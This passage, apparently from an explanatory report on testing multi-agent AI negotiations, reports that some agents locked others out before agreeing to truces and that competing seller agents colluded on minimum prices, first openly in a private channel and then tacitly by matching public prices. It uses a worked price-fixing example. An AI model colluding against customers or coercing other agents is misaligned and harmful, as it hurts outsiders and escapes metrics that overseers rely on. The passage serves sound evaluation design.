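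Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, though in some of those an agent had locked the others out and then reversed it. A record of only the final agreements would count those truces as successes and omit how the agents had treated each other beforehand. Role-plays in which agents can only talk and sign can't reveal this behaviour.

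### Deals that harm outsiders

A deal that leaves both parties better off than walking away can still do more harm than good if people outside the talks lose more than the parties gain. Price-fixing is the standard example. Suppose three shops each buy a product for €10, sell it for €11 and have 100 customers. They agree to charge €14, and each then sells 80. Each shop's profit rises from €100 to €320, so together they gain €660. The customers who still buy pay €720 more in total, and another 60 people go without.

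This is a valid agreement with a large joint surplus under the definitions used to score a role-play, because the surplus includes only the negotiating parties. A designer who wants to measure cooperation that benefits people more widely also has to count the effects on everyone else.

Anthropic tested whether agents would make such deals. Between three and eight agents sold the same product and had the same wholesale cost, and each had to maximise its own profit. With a private channel to talk in, they started colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

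The researchers then removed every direct channel between the agents. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Because they never negotiated or signed anything, a deal rate would not have detected their cooperation.
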